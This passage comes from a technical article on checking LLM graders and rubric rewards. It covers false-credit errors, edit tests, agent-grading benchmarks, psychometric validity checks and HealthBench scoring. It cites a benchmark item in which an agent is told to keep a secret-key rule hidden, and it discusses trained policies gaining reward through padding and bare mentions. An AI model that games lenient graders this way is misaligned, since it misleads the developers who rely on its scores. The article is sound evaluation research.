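They tested the panel against medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They measured accuracy by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, and reported scores out of 100. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. By the experts' standard, the panel was no better than GPT-OSS-120B, and GPT-4o-mini was only four to six points behind. The comparison used different rubrics and answers from older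 models, so it doesn't show how accurate the panel was on the answers that training produced.

### Three kinds of false credit

The four training runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit and the whole panel refused it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the graders' explanations and wrote a sentence on what had gone wrong, without mentioning the subject matter. A smaller model then sorted the sentences by kind of error. The table gives the share of each kind, with invented examples about fever.

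| What the grader did | Share | Example criterion | Answer that gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Names a stiff neck as a warning sign and says to seek emergency care for it | Names a stiff neck but doesn't say what to do |
| Inferred content that the answer never states | 34.6% | Tells the parent not to give aspirin | Recommends paracetamol and doesn't mention aspirin |
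| Matched the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | Says how long to wait between doses of paracetamol | Gives general advice on using paracetamol safely |

The graders' most common mistake, at 32.9 per cent of cases, was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. The grading prompt had told them to refuse credit unless an answer met every part, so the instruction alone was not enough. A safer method is to ask the grader about each part separately and have a program give credit only if the grader marks both as met. This keeps the author's requirement that an answer meet both parts, whereas giving separate points for each part would allow partial credit.

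The same prompt contains an exception that rubric authors could easily overlook. If a criterion uses "such as", "for example" or "including", an answer doesn't need to contain every example. Someone who writes "lists warning signs, including a stiff neck and a rash that doesn't fade" may want both signs, but a grader following this prompt should accept one. Rubric authors therefore need to know the grader's instructions before they write criteria, and should avoid "including" when every item matters.

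GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three kinds of mistake were nearly the same for both graders and changed little during training. The three kinds are therefore a useful checklist for testing other graders. The exact proportions are less certain because they depend on how the two models described and sorted the cases.

### Testing a grader with edited text

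False credit is easier to find when the tester already knows what should change the verdict. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, make small edits to a text and check whether the grader responds to the right ones. Write $J(x)$ for the grader's verdict on a text $x$, and $Tx$ for the text after an edit $T$. Two probabilities describe the grader:

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \quad \text{when the edit leaves the quality unchanged}$$

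$$R = \Pr[J(x) \ne J(Tx)] \quad \text{when the edit changes the quality}$$

$S$ is the grader's stability and $R$ its sensitivity. A tester needs both measures, because a grader that gives every text the same verdict has perfect stability but no sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has perfect sensitivity but no stability.

The quality in this study was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits made a claim broader, such as changing "the drug may shorten coughs in toddlers" to "the drug may shorten coughs in children". Others kept the same group but made the claim stronger, as in "the drug shortens coughs in toddlers". The control edits changed only formatting, formality or clause order.

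A model wrote the edits, and three human annotators decided whether each one changed what the text claimed. They worked independently and did not know which version was the original. A majority judged that 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim did so. Only 96 of the 190 control edits passed the check. The annotators disagreed too often about edits that added length, partly because some padding, such as "as is well known", adds a claim.

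The researchers asked seven graders for numerical scores and converted these to verdicts, using cut-offs chosen to give every grader a stability of at least 0.90. On average, the graders changed their verdicts after about 5 per cent of the control edits (a stability of 0.945) but only about 32 per cent of the edits that mattered (a sensitivity of 0.319). Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

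Sensitivity was 0.383 for broader claims and 0.262 for stronger ones, and all seven graders were less sensitive to the stronger claims. They were least sensitive to the removal of a hedge such as "may", which changed the verdict only 21 per cent of the time. This matters for criteria such as "avoids stating a single certain diagnosis", where one hedge can decide whether the answer passes.

This insensitivity may not generalize, because most of the seven graders were small or inexpensive models and the test used a single kind of quality. A grader may also have noticed a change and lowered its score, but not by enough to cross the cut-off. The stability figure may overstate how stable the graders are, since the final test had no edits that added length and graders are known to prefer long answers.

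Chen and colleagues think such weaknesses went unnoticed partly because the usual test sets are too easy to pass. These sets contain pairs of answers labelled to show which is better, and developers judge a grader by how often its choice matches the label. The researchers trained simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. On four public sets, these predictors matched the label 55 to 67 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They did best on MT-Bench, whose labels come from human votes.

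RewardBench, another of the sets, limits the length of the better answers to try to prevent a bias towards long ones. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer picks the better one in 59.7 per cent of pairs.

Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that high agreement with such labels isn't evidence of validity. A grader that matched the human votes 90 per cent of the time on MT-Bench would do much better than surface features can explain. People may also have voted for longer answers for good reasons, such as completeness. But a grader's score on such a set should be compared with the best surface predictor's as well as with chance, because a score of 70 per cent on MT-Bench is 20 points above chance but less than 3 points above the surface predictor.

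### Graders for agent tasks

An AI agent's work is harder to grade than a single answer, because the evidence for a criterion may lie in several places. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, which tests graders against human verdicts on 2,458 criteria. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, which average about 7,000 tokens (word fragments), and 843 concern records of programming agents at work, which average about 49,000 tokens.

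In one example, a hidden instruction tells an agent never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. A user asks for a key, and the agent refuses, explaining that a strict rule forbids it from exposing secrets. The criterion prohibits the agent from quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The grader gives credit because the agent kept the key secret, even though the agent paraphrased the rule when it refused.

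Peng and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the grader's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. A grader that marked every criterion as met would score 50. The best grader for research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7, and the best for programming, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4. Human annotators, judged against the final verdicts, averaged 94.5 on research reports and 90.5 on programming, so the best models were about as accurate as a trained person.

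Cheaper graders did much worse on programming. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, scored 88.9 on research reports but 77.1 on programming, and only 73.6 on criteria about how the agent used its tools. So developers can't assume that a grader that works well for medical answers will work as well for agents.

RuVerBench probably understates the errors that a developer would meet in practice, because it excludes criteria that are ambiguous or combine several independent conditions. The most common failure in Mahmoud and colleagues' study was accepting a response that met only part of a compound criterion. Peng and colleagues still found that partial credit was one of the two main errors. In the other, the grader added a requirement that the criterion didn't contain, such as particular wording.

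The three leading models made mistakes on mostly different items. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by 16 per cent for research reports and 21 per cent for programming. A second grader from another company can therefore catch many of the first one's errors. Repeating the verdict with the same grader also helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes.

Stricter instructions had mixed effects. A prompt that required explicit and complete evidence raised GPT-OSS-120B's programming score by 8.5 points but lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, by 9.2 points. When one request covered four or five programming criteria, every grader that Peng and colleagues tested became less accurate, often by more than ten points. The effect was small for research reports, and Mahmoud and colleagues similarly found that grading medical criteria one at a time changed agreement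 with experts by less than 1.5 points.

### A procedure for checking a grader

Developers should start by choosing answers similar to those the grader will score. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate graders on answers from the untrained policy, where GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9 per cent of medical criteria. Yet by the end of training, most of the new credit it gave was false. A better sample includes answers from the untrained policy, a short trial run and at least one other model. It also includes answers edited to fail a particular criterion, for example by deleting half of what the criterion requires, replacing a claim with a general remark on the topic or removing a hedge.

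Two people who know the subject should then judge each criterion separately, without seeing the grader's verdict. The criterion's author can settle disagreements, since they are about what the criterion was meant to require. If the experts often disagree about a criterion, the developer should rewrite it before blaming the grader. In RuVerBench, two groups of annotators agreed on only 90.4 per cent of criteria, even after the designers had removed the unclear ones. The developer can use a panel of models to check more answers, but only after comparing the panel's verdicts with the experts'.

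The developer should report errors separately for each type of criterion. The invented example below covers 600 verdicts, 200 for each of three types. A false credit is a criterion that the grader passed but the experts judged unmet, and a missed credit is the reverse. An answer fails a criterion if it contains a fault that the criterion forbids.

| Type of criterion | Unmet, according to experts | False credits | Missed credits | Agreement | Unmet criteria that got credit | Credits that were false |
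|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a single fact | 80 | 4 | 6 | 95% | 5% | 3% |
| Requires two things together | 140 | 28 | 2 | 85% | 20% | 33% |
| Avoids a fault | 10 | 7 | 1 | 96% | 70% | 4% |

The grader overlooks seven of the ten faults, and a third of the credit it gives for compound criteria is false, even though overall agreement is 92 per cent. The criteria about faults have the highest agreement in the table because nearly every answer avoids the fault, so a grader could reach 95 per cent agreement on them by passing every answer. In the last two columns, the share of unmet criteria that got credit measures how easily a bad answer can pass, and the share of credits that were false measures how much of the current reward is unearned.

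Ten faulty answers are too few for a reliable estimate of how often the grader overlooks the fault. If it overlooks seven of the ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 89 per cent. The developer can get a better estimate by writing more answers that contain the fault, instead of waiting for the policy to produce them.

In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) argue that false passes matter more than overall agreement when grading agents, since a false pass can lead to the release of a broken agent, while a false fail usually leads only to another attempt. They used attempts with known outcomes to improve the wording of a rubric. On customer-service tasks, the share of failed attempts that the grader passed fell from 17.3 to 11.5 per cent, with no significant change in agreement. That difference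 is only three attempts, so the result is more useful as an example of measuring false passes than as evidence that the method works. In training, missed credits also need attention, especially for criteria with a veto.

The remedy depends on where the errors are. A developer can split compound criteria, tighten the wording of criteria that the grader marks as met when an answer merely mentions the topic, or use a stronger grader for the few types of criteria that need one. After each change, the developer should repeat the check on new answers, because adjusting a prompt to fix one set of mistakes may cause others. The developer should also repeat the check during training, as the policy's answers move away from those in the original sample.

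Even perfect agreement with experts would not establish that a rubric grader is valid. The experts judge only the criteria they receive, so their agreement with the grader can't reveal a missing one. Research on essay scoring had the same limitation. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000) noted in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* that many studies compared the software's scores with human scores, but few compared them with independent signs of writing skill.

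## Looking for omissions before the score is used

To find missing criteria, a developer needs evidence from outside the rubric, such as the effect of deliberately changing an answer or the opinion of a judge who hasn't seen the criteria. Most of the methods come from educational and psychological testing. Each relies on something that is usually true of human candidates but may not be of a language model.

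### Editing answers to see what moves the reward

The easiest check is to change an answer in a known way and score it again. Testing specialists run similar experiments on people. In Messick's example, scores on a knowledge test should rise after candidates are taught the subject. A rubric builder can edit the answer instead, which is quicker and changes one thing at a time.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made such edits to an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. The table gives the average change in reward, in points out of 100. The middle column uses a weighted sum that includes the extra criterion, which is whether the answer stays within the question and suits the person asking.

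| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Sum with the extra criterion | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +3.0 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | −1.6 | −3.8 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.9 | +3.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −4.6 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.5 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.7 | +1.0 |

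A paraphrase should not change the score, so its average change of about 1 point is a baseline for the other edits. The scores of individual answers may have changed by more, with increases and decreases cancelling out in the average.

The weighted sum did badly on several edits, for different reasons. Naming an item raised the reward by 7.3 points because a bare mention was enough to satisfy a criterion, so the fault is in the criterion's wording or in the grader. Adding a needless test did not lower the reward because no criterion penalized it, which is an omission. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, or 2 points compared with a paraphrase. The relevant criterion may carry little weight, as in the car-accident rubric, or the answer may repeat the advice elsewhere. A developer can tell these causes apart by checking which criteria received different verdicts after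 the edit.

The middle column shows how the same edits can test a proposed repair. The extra criterion made the reward fall when an answer recommended a needless test, but it didn't increase the penalty for deleting the key advice. On that criterion alone, the training grader failed 54 per cent of the original answers, 56 per cent after paraphrasing, 57 per cent after the researchers deleted the key sentence, and 82 per cent after they added more rubric terms. The criterion therefore discourages padding but hardly responds to missing advice.

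Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required had the largest effect. It raised the weighted sum by 22.7 points in medicine, while the share of answers that passed a separate check for unhelpful or repeated material fell by 25 percentage points. Results from one rubric may not hold for another. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in only 37 of 300 medical cases but in 195 of 300 science cases, where many criteria require a derivation.

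Before running the test, testers must decide how each edit should affect the score. Chen and colleagues, who used edits to test graders, note that this depends on the criterion. More formal wording is irrelevant if the criterion is accuracy but relevant if it is tone. A two-word change can alter a claim, and a rewritten paragraph can preserve it, so the size of an edit doesn't show how it should affect the score.

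When a medical student brings up meningitis unprompted, an examiner can usually take it as a sign that the student knows something about it. A language model can easily add the word to any answer about fever, so a criterion that worked well in an oral examination may fail as a reward. Edit tests expose this weakness, but they can only reveal faults that the tester thought to introduce.

### Comparing the rubric with an overall judgement

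A judge who hasn't seen the rubric may object to something the rubric's author never considered. A developer can compare such a judge's preferences with the rubric scores, as the clinical studies compared examiners' overall ratings with checklist marks. For language models, the developer usually shows the judge a prompt and two anonymous answers, asks which is better, and asks again with the order reversed. The developer then looks for pairs in which the judge prefers the answer with the lower rubric score both times.

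The judge's reasons are more useful than the number of disagreements. The invented examples below concern answers about a feverish baby.

| Judge's objection to the higher-scoring answer | What the developer finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The urgent advice comes after two pages on home care | No criterion mentions order or length | Rubric omission |
| It doesn't say what to do about a stiff neck | A criterion requires this, but the grader gave credit | Grader error |
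| It never asks the baby's age | The grader failed the criterion, but other points made up for it | Combining rule |
| It sounds less confident | Clinicians don't consider confidence part of good advice | The judge's bias |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows why the reasons for a judge's preference matter. In medicine, both of its judges preferred the untrained model to the one trained on a weighted sum, but in science they disagreed. Across 300 pairs of science answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answer in 262 and the untrained model's in 3, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained model's in 15 and the untrained model's in 151. The trained model's science answers covered more but were less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently gave the extra coverage more weight than the added length, and GPT-5.6-luna did the opposite. Neither judge is simply wrong, so the developer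 has to decide whether the construct includes concision.

Judges without a rubric still get instructions, which can determine the result. The judges in this study were told to consider whether an answer avoids unnecessary length, which built in some preference for shorter answers. A developer should try at least one neutral prompt that asks only which answer would help the user more.

The choice of judge matters even more. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models decide whether answers were accurate. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and a more detailed prompt reduced it by 28.9 points, although the judges' accuracy rarely changed much. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found a similar pattern when 12 models marked school essays. On the Portuguese essays, the models' average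 marks differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 1,000, yet their correlations with human marks all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Having the same judge compare two answers avoids this problem, because its harshness applies to both.

As with graders, a second judge helps most if it comes from another company. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. Two models from one family may therefore agree because they share a bias.

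Human examiners have clinical experience beyond the checklist, but a language model judge may be helping to check a rubric it wrote. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's grouped criteria and judged the results. When another model wrote the groups for one training run, the appropriateness score changed by less than two points. That is reassuring about this study, but the two models could still have missed the same things.

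More than one expert should therefore read some of the disagreements. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared model judges with three examiners on Thai law essays. A judge's correlation with the human marks varied by up to 0.25 depending on which examiner it was compared with, though the study used only three essay questions.

Experts should also explain their views in words. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a language model used a rubric to score teaching activities that several AI systems had designed. All the systems scored near the maximum on some criteria. Teachers' numerical ratings were inconclusive too, but their comments described clear differences in creativity and usefulness, which a developer who collected only ratings would have missed.

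Held-out criteria are a more consistent alternative to an overall judgement. Someone other than the rubric's author writes them, and the developer keeps them out of the reward. If the same grader scores both lists, its general leniency can't explain why one score rises and the other falls. The grader still needs checking against experts. On the 34 physician criteria that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* held out, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with individual physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician (balanced F1, where 1 is perfect). It did worst on the criteria for complex responses, where it scored 0.45 and the average physician scored 0.57. Like any list, held-out criteria can reveal only the omissions that their writers noticed.

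### Correlations with other measures

Correlations across many answers show whether the rubric agrees with other measures of the same quality. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a table of such correlations, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. It covers at least two qualities, each measured by at least two methods. Scores for the same quality should agree across methods (convergent evidence), and scores for different qualities should stay distinct (discriminant evidence).

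In the invented example below, a rubric and a group of physicians each score the same answers for urgency (whether the answer conveys how serious the situation is) and for clarity. The diagonal gives each score's reliability.

| | Rubric: urgency | Rubric: clarity | Physicians: urgency | Physicians: clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric: urgency | 0.80 | | | |
| Rubric: clarity | 0.70 | 0.82 | | |
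| Physicians: urgency | **0.48** | 0.36 | 0.90 | |
| Physicians: clarity | 0.33 | **0.41** | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The bold figures compare the same quality across methods. They are higher than the neighbouring 0.36 and 0.33, which compare different qualities across methods, so the rubric scores contain some information specific to each quality. But the rubric's two scores correlate at 0.70, higher than either bold figure. The physicians' two ratings correlate at only 0.38, which suggests that the 0.70 isn't simply due to good answers being both urgent and clear. Something in the rubric or its grader, such as a preference for long answers, is probably raising both scores.

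The correlation of 0.48 understates how closely the two urgency scores are related, because random error in either one weakens it. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}} = \frac{0.48}{\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.90}} \approx 0.57$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two scores. Squaring the corrected value gives 0.32, so the rubric's and physicians' scores would share about 32 per cent of their variance if neither contained random error.

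Omissions from the rubric, such as not checking whether urgent advice is easy to find, may explain only part of the other 68 per cent. Some of it may be irrelevant variance in the rubric score, including mistakes that the grader repeats every time. Some may reflect the physicians' own habits, such as favouring a formal tone. The correlation cannot separate these causes, so the developer has to read answers where the two scores differ widely to learn why.

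The result also depends on which kind of reliability is used in the formula. The 0.90 might mean that the same physicians gave similar ratings a week later. If different physicians agreed at only 0.60, using that figure instead would give a corrected correlation of 0.69 and a shared variance of 48 per cent. Sample size adds more uncertainty, since with 100 answers an observed correlation of 0.48 is compatible with true values from about 0.31 to 0.62.

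Campbell and Fiske's method requires measures that err for different reasons. A written test and a supervisor's rating usually do, but two language model judges may not. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) built such a table for personality scores. It used human ratings as its main standard for behaviour because model judges might share biases with the models they rated. The table compared two questionnaires, so agreement between them could partly reflect how models answer questionnaires. *From Many Voices to One* combines several model judges' scores using a statistical method meant to separate quality from confounders such as answer length. This may reduce known biases, but it can't recover a quality that none of the judges' scores reflect.

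Developers also need to choose which answers to compute the correlation over. If a study compares 20 models ranging from very weak to very strong, almost any two measures will correlate, because the strong models do better on both. The correlation can disappear among models of similar quality. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, when the comparison was limited to ten leading models, differences between them accounted for only 1.9 to 4.2 per cent of the variation in scores on three of four question sets. GRPO compares several answers that one policy gives to the same prompt, so for a rubric used as a reward, the relevant correlation is between rubric scores and expert judgments within each prompt.

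### Whether the criteria measure separate things

A developer can study internal structure using verdicts the grader has already given. Factor analysis identifies a smaller number of underlying qualities, called factors, that could explain the correlations between criteria. Suppose that answers that list warning signs also tend to say when to call an ambulance, but that neither is related to using plain language. The analysis would find one factor behind the first two criteria and another behind the third. The method works best when the same criteria apply to every answer. If each prompt has its own rubric, the developer first has to sort the criteria into common categories, such as urgency and missing facts, and then analyse the category scores.

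A rubric that is meant to measure five qualities but produces one factor is probably measuring something general, such as whether the grader liked the answer. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four models rated answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, although concise answers are often incomplete and a well-written answer can be false. Some of the overlap may be real, because better models tend to do better on several criteria. The four judges are also old now, and newer graders may separate the criteria better.

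Feuer and colleagues also tested whether each judge's overall verdict followed from its own scores on the five criteria. The scores failed to explain 26 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and about 90 per cent in those of DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. A large unexplained share can mean that something outside the criteria affects the verdicts, or only that the verdicts are erratic. A developer can tell the difference by asking the judge for its overall verdict again. If the verdict stays the same but the scores don't explain it, the judge's explanation may include a criterion missing from the list.

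Human markers also let a general impression affect separate marks, which testing specialists call the halo effect. Sunkavalli found the effect in the models' essay marks, but found no convincing evidence that it was stronger than in trained human markers. Scoring each quality in a separate request halved the effect. When Feuer and colleagues scored the criteria separately, the raw scores changed greatly but the ranking of models stayed much the same. Separate requests are therefore worth trying, but a developer should check the correlations again afterwards.

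High correlations between criteria also raise internal consistency, the figure that test developers often report as a sign of quality. For $K$ criteria with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$, its standardised form is

$$\alpha = \frac{K\bar{r}}{1 + (K-1)\bar{r}}$$

A rubric that covers less can have higher internal consistency. Ten criteria that are all about home-care advice and correlate with each other at 0.5 have an internal consistency of 0.91. Ten criteria spread over urgency, missing facts, home care and clarity might correlate at only 0.1, which gives 0.53. The first list scores higher only because its criteria measure nearly the same thing. Removing criteria that don't correlate with the rest raises internal consistency further and could remove the only criterion about brevity.

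*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a related failure when researchers give human personality questionnaires to language models. Training makes models agreeable, so they endorse almost every socially desirable statement. Their answers then form one general factor, with high internal consistency, instead of the separate traits found in people. Researchers therefore can't assume that a structure established with human candidates holds for a model's answers. A set of polished answers from one policy could have the same effect on rubric scores, so the analysis should include answers of varied quality from several sources.

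### What reliability figures say about the grader

Internal consistency is also easy to mistake for evidence about the grader. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested this with short science answers built from known facts, so the correct verdict on every criterion was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked each answer against ten criteria and gave usable verdicts for 180 answers. Internal consistency was 0.5223 for the grader's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A developer who reported 0.52 as the grader's reliability would have reported almost the same figure for a perfect grader.

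Internal consistency depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the grader's measured error rate of 4.72 per cent, changing only that spread moved internal consistency from 0.01 to 0.68. A grader with a 10 per cent error rate had an internal consistency of 0.451 on one set of answers, and a grader with twice as many errors had 0.457 on a more varied set.

Two other statistics from testing mislead in a similar way when a score decides whether an answer passes. With a pass mark of five criteria, Haiku's decision was correct for 92.8 per cent of answers. The dependability index, which compares how far answers lie from the pass mark with the size of the errors, was 0.60. For the correct verdicts it was lower, at 0.54, so it can't be an estimate of accuracy. Livingston and Lewis's method gave only 0.78 for the correct verdicts, because it treats the ten criteria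 as a sample from a larger set and estimates whether another sample would give the same result.

That last question is relevant to omissions, but the method can be used to answer it only if the criteria resemble a random sample. Rubric authors tend to miss the same kinds of criteria, so a second list from the same author could omit the same things as the first.

In testing, a study of markers needs several markers, because one marker's habits can't be separated from the difficulty of the test. A single grader with a single prompt has the same problem, and running it again measures only how much its verdicts vary by chance. Zhu recommends comparing the grader's verdicts with correct ones or rewording its instructions, and computing each statistic on the correct verdicts as well. Comparison with the correct verdicts showed that Haiku credited 10.4 per cent of missing facts and rejected only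 0.1 per cent of those present. Five of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which to rewrite. The experiment used only one grader, and real criteria are harder to judge than its constructed facts, but neither limitation affects the argument about what the statistics can separate.

The choice of reliability also affects the correction for random error. If a developer put 0.52 into the earlier formula instead of 0.80, the corrected correlation between the rubric and the physicians would rise from 0.57 to 0.70. A rubric with varied criteria would then appear closer to the physicians only because its criteria differ from one another.

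### Answers from groups known to differ

The most expensive check is to have people of different ability answer the same prompts. Messick suggests comparing how novices and experts solve problems. If experienced clinicians don't outscore students, as happened in the 1999 study of psychiatric interviews, something is wrong with the rubric or the grader.

The developer should then look at each criterion on which the students did better, since it may reward thoroughness that doesn't help the parent. The best clinicians' answers are also worth reading for useful things that earned no points.

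Clinicians may score higher only because they use medical terms that the grader recognises, so a difference in the expected direction is limited evidence that the rubric measures what it is meant to. A third group, such as fluent writers without medical training who are allowed to search the web, can test this explanation. If they score as high as the clinicians, the rubric is probably rewarding vocabulary or thoroughness.

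Developers often replace the two groups of people with a strong and a weak language model. This is much cheaper, but the comparison can be circular because a model's reputation may come from benchmarks that use similar rubrics, whereas a clinician's expertise is known from training and practice. As with Rubricon's filter, the strong model may also be worse at what the rubric omits. If the rubric omits brevity, comparing answers of similar length helps.

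The comparison is more reliable when an answer key can sort the groups. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had GPT-5 solve mathematics problems several times and separated the correct attempts from the flawed ones by their final answers. GPT-5 then wrote criteria describing what distinguished the two groups. But solutions with correct final answers can still contain errors. In a separate sample from a smaller model, 18.2 per cent of the steps in such solutions were wrong. Medical advice has no answer key, so experts would have to sort the answers first, without using the rubric.

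### An audit of the fever rubric

A developer could look for omissions in the 19-criterion draft about feverish children as follows. The sample sizes are suggestions, and a rubric used for important decisions would need larger ones.

1. **Edit 50 answers in six ways.** Delete the advice on when to seek emergency care, move it to the end, remove the question about the baby's age, name meningitis without explaining it, add 500 words on home care, and paraphrase the whole answer. With the originals this takes 6,650 grader requests. The warning signs are a deletion that costs no more than a paraphrase, or a bare mention or padding that raises the score.
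2. **Compare 200 pairs of answers without the rubric.** Use judges from two companies, show each pair in both orders, and have two clinicians read 40 of the cases in which a judge and the rubric disagree. Sort their objections into omissions, grader errors, effects of the combining rule and biases of the judge. Score the same answers on the two held-out physician criteria.
3. **Study the existing verdicts.** Group the criteria by topic and check whether the scores for urgency, missing facts and home care can be told apart. Report the spread of the answers beside any reliability figure.
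4. **Collect clinicians' ratings of 100 answers.** Ask for separate ratings of urgency and clarity, with several answers to each prompt, and calculate the correlations within prompts. Read the ten answers on which the clinicians and the rubric differ most.
5. **Have 20 clinicians and 20 students answer the same prompts.** Do this only after fixing what the cheaper checks found, because their time is the most expensive part of the audit. Limit the length of the answers so that students can't win by writing more.

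The developer should write down what would count as a failure before seeing any results. The draft rubric would probably fail at the first step. It has no criteria for finding out missing facts, so removing the question about the baby's age would not change the score.

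## Deciding what a model-graded benchmark score supports

A benchmark with a sound rubric can still rank models misleadingly if its prompts omit some of what people will ask the models to do, so readers of a score have to examine the prompts as well as the criteria. HealthBench is a useful example because OpenAI published its criteria and other researchers have studied both its conversations and its grading.

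### What HealthBench covers

In each of the 5,000 conversations, the model under test writes the next reply to a member of the public or a health professional. The median conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese benchmark. Most criteria apply to only one conversation. Another 34, which physicians agreed on, apply across many conversations. The two criteria that the fever answer failed are among these 34. Two subsets have their own scores. Consensus applies only the 34 shared criteria to 3,671 conversations, and Hard consists of 1,000 conversations that even leading models handle badly.

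To check the grading, 186 physicians judged whether answers met the shared criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed these 60,896 judgements and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. They disagreed most about whether an answer sought missing context (30.0 per cent). The original grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. But this check did not cover the criteria written for individual conversations, which made up 85 per cent of those that *Does the Citation Matter?* reused.

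Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that benchmark authors could reduce disagreement by filling such gaps in the conversations. But this could also narrow the construct, because an adviser who reads "My baby has a fever" has to notice what the message leaves out.

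Changing the grader can also shift the scores. *MeditronFO* (2026) rescored one model's answers with Gemma-4-31B, which agreed with physicians slightly better than the physicians agreed with each other. The resulting Consensus score was still 6.4 points below the one OpenAI had published. The gap differed between types of criteria, so no single correction can make scores from the two graders comparable.

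HealthBench's conversations leave out a good deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported 49 languages, but *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) identified 32, with 85 per cent of the conversations in English. Most conversations are synthetic, and they are too short to test follow-up care or handovers between specialists. Only 1,030 mention the patient's age, and 368 of those concern someone under 18. Others may involve children without giving an age, but a claim about advice to parents would still rest on a small part of the benchmark.

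Liu and Liu also consider rare diseases underrepresented, at 4.7 per cent of disease mentions. That share may be enough to support a claim about everyday questions but too small to support one about a tool meant to catch unusual illnesses. Similarly, a clinic in Nairobi would want evidence from local cases, such as those written for the Kenyan study *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*.

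*GAPS* (2025) objects instead that HealthBench's criteria have no formal link to medical evidence and no explanation of why some matter more than others. It bases its own rubrics on clinical guidelines, which makes each criterion easier to justify. But guidelines may offer little help in judging whether a worried parent could find the urgent advice in a long answer.

### Correcting for length

Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) therefore corrects HealthBench scores for length. Hicks and colleagues defined the method in *HealthBench Professional* (2026), which introduced a benchmark of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant for clinicians. OpenAI estimated the effect of length by running several of its own models at different levels of verbosity. The corrected score is

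$$S_{\text{adj}} = S - b\,\frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

where $S$ is the raw score out of 100, $L$ is the average answer length in characters, and $b$ is the penalty for each extra 500 characters. The penalty is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for Hard, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional and 0.20 for Consensus. For example, GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters on HealthBench, which costs it 13.3 points.

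| Model | Average length on HealthBench | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, corrected | Consensus, raw | Consensus, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 96.0 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 95.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 94.7 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 96.4 | 96.3 |
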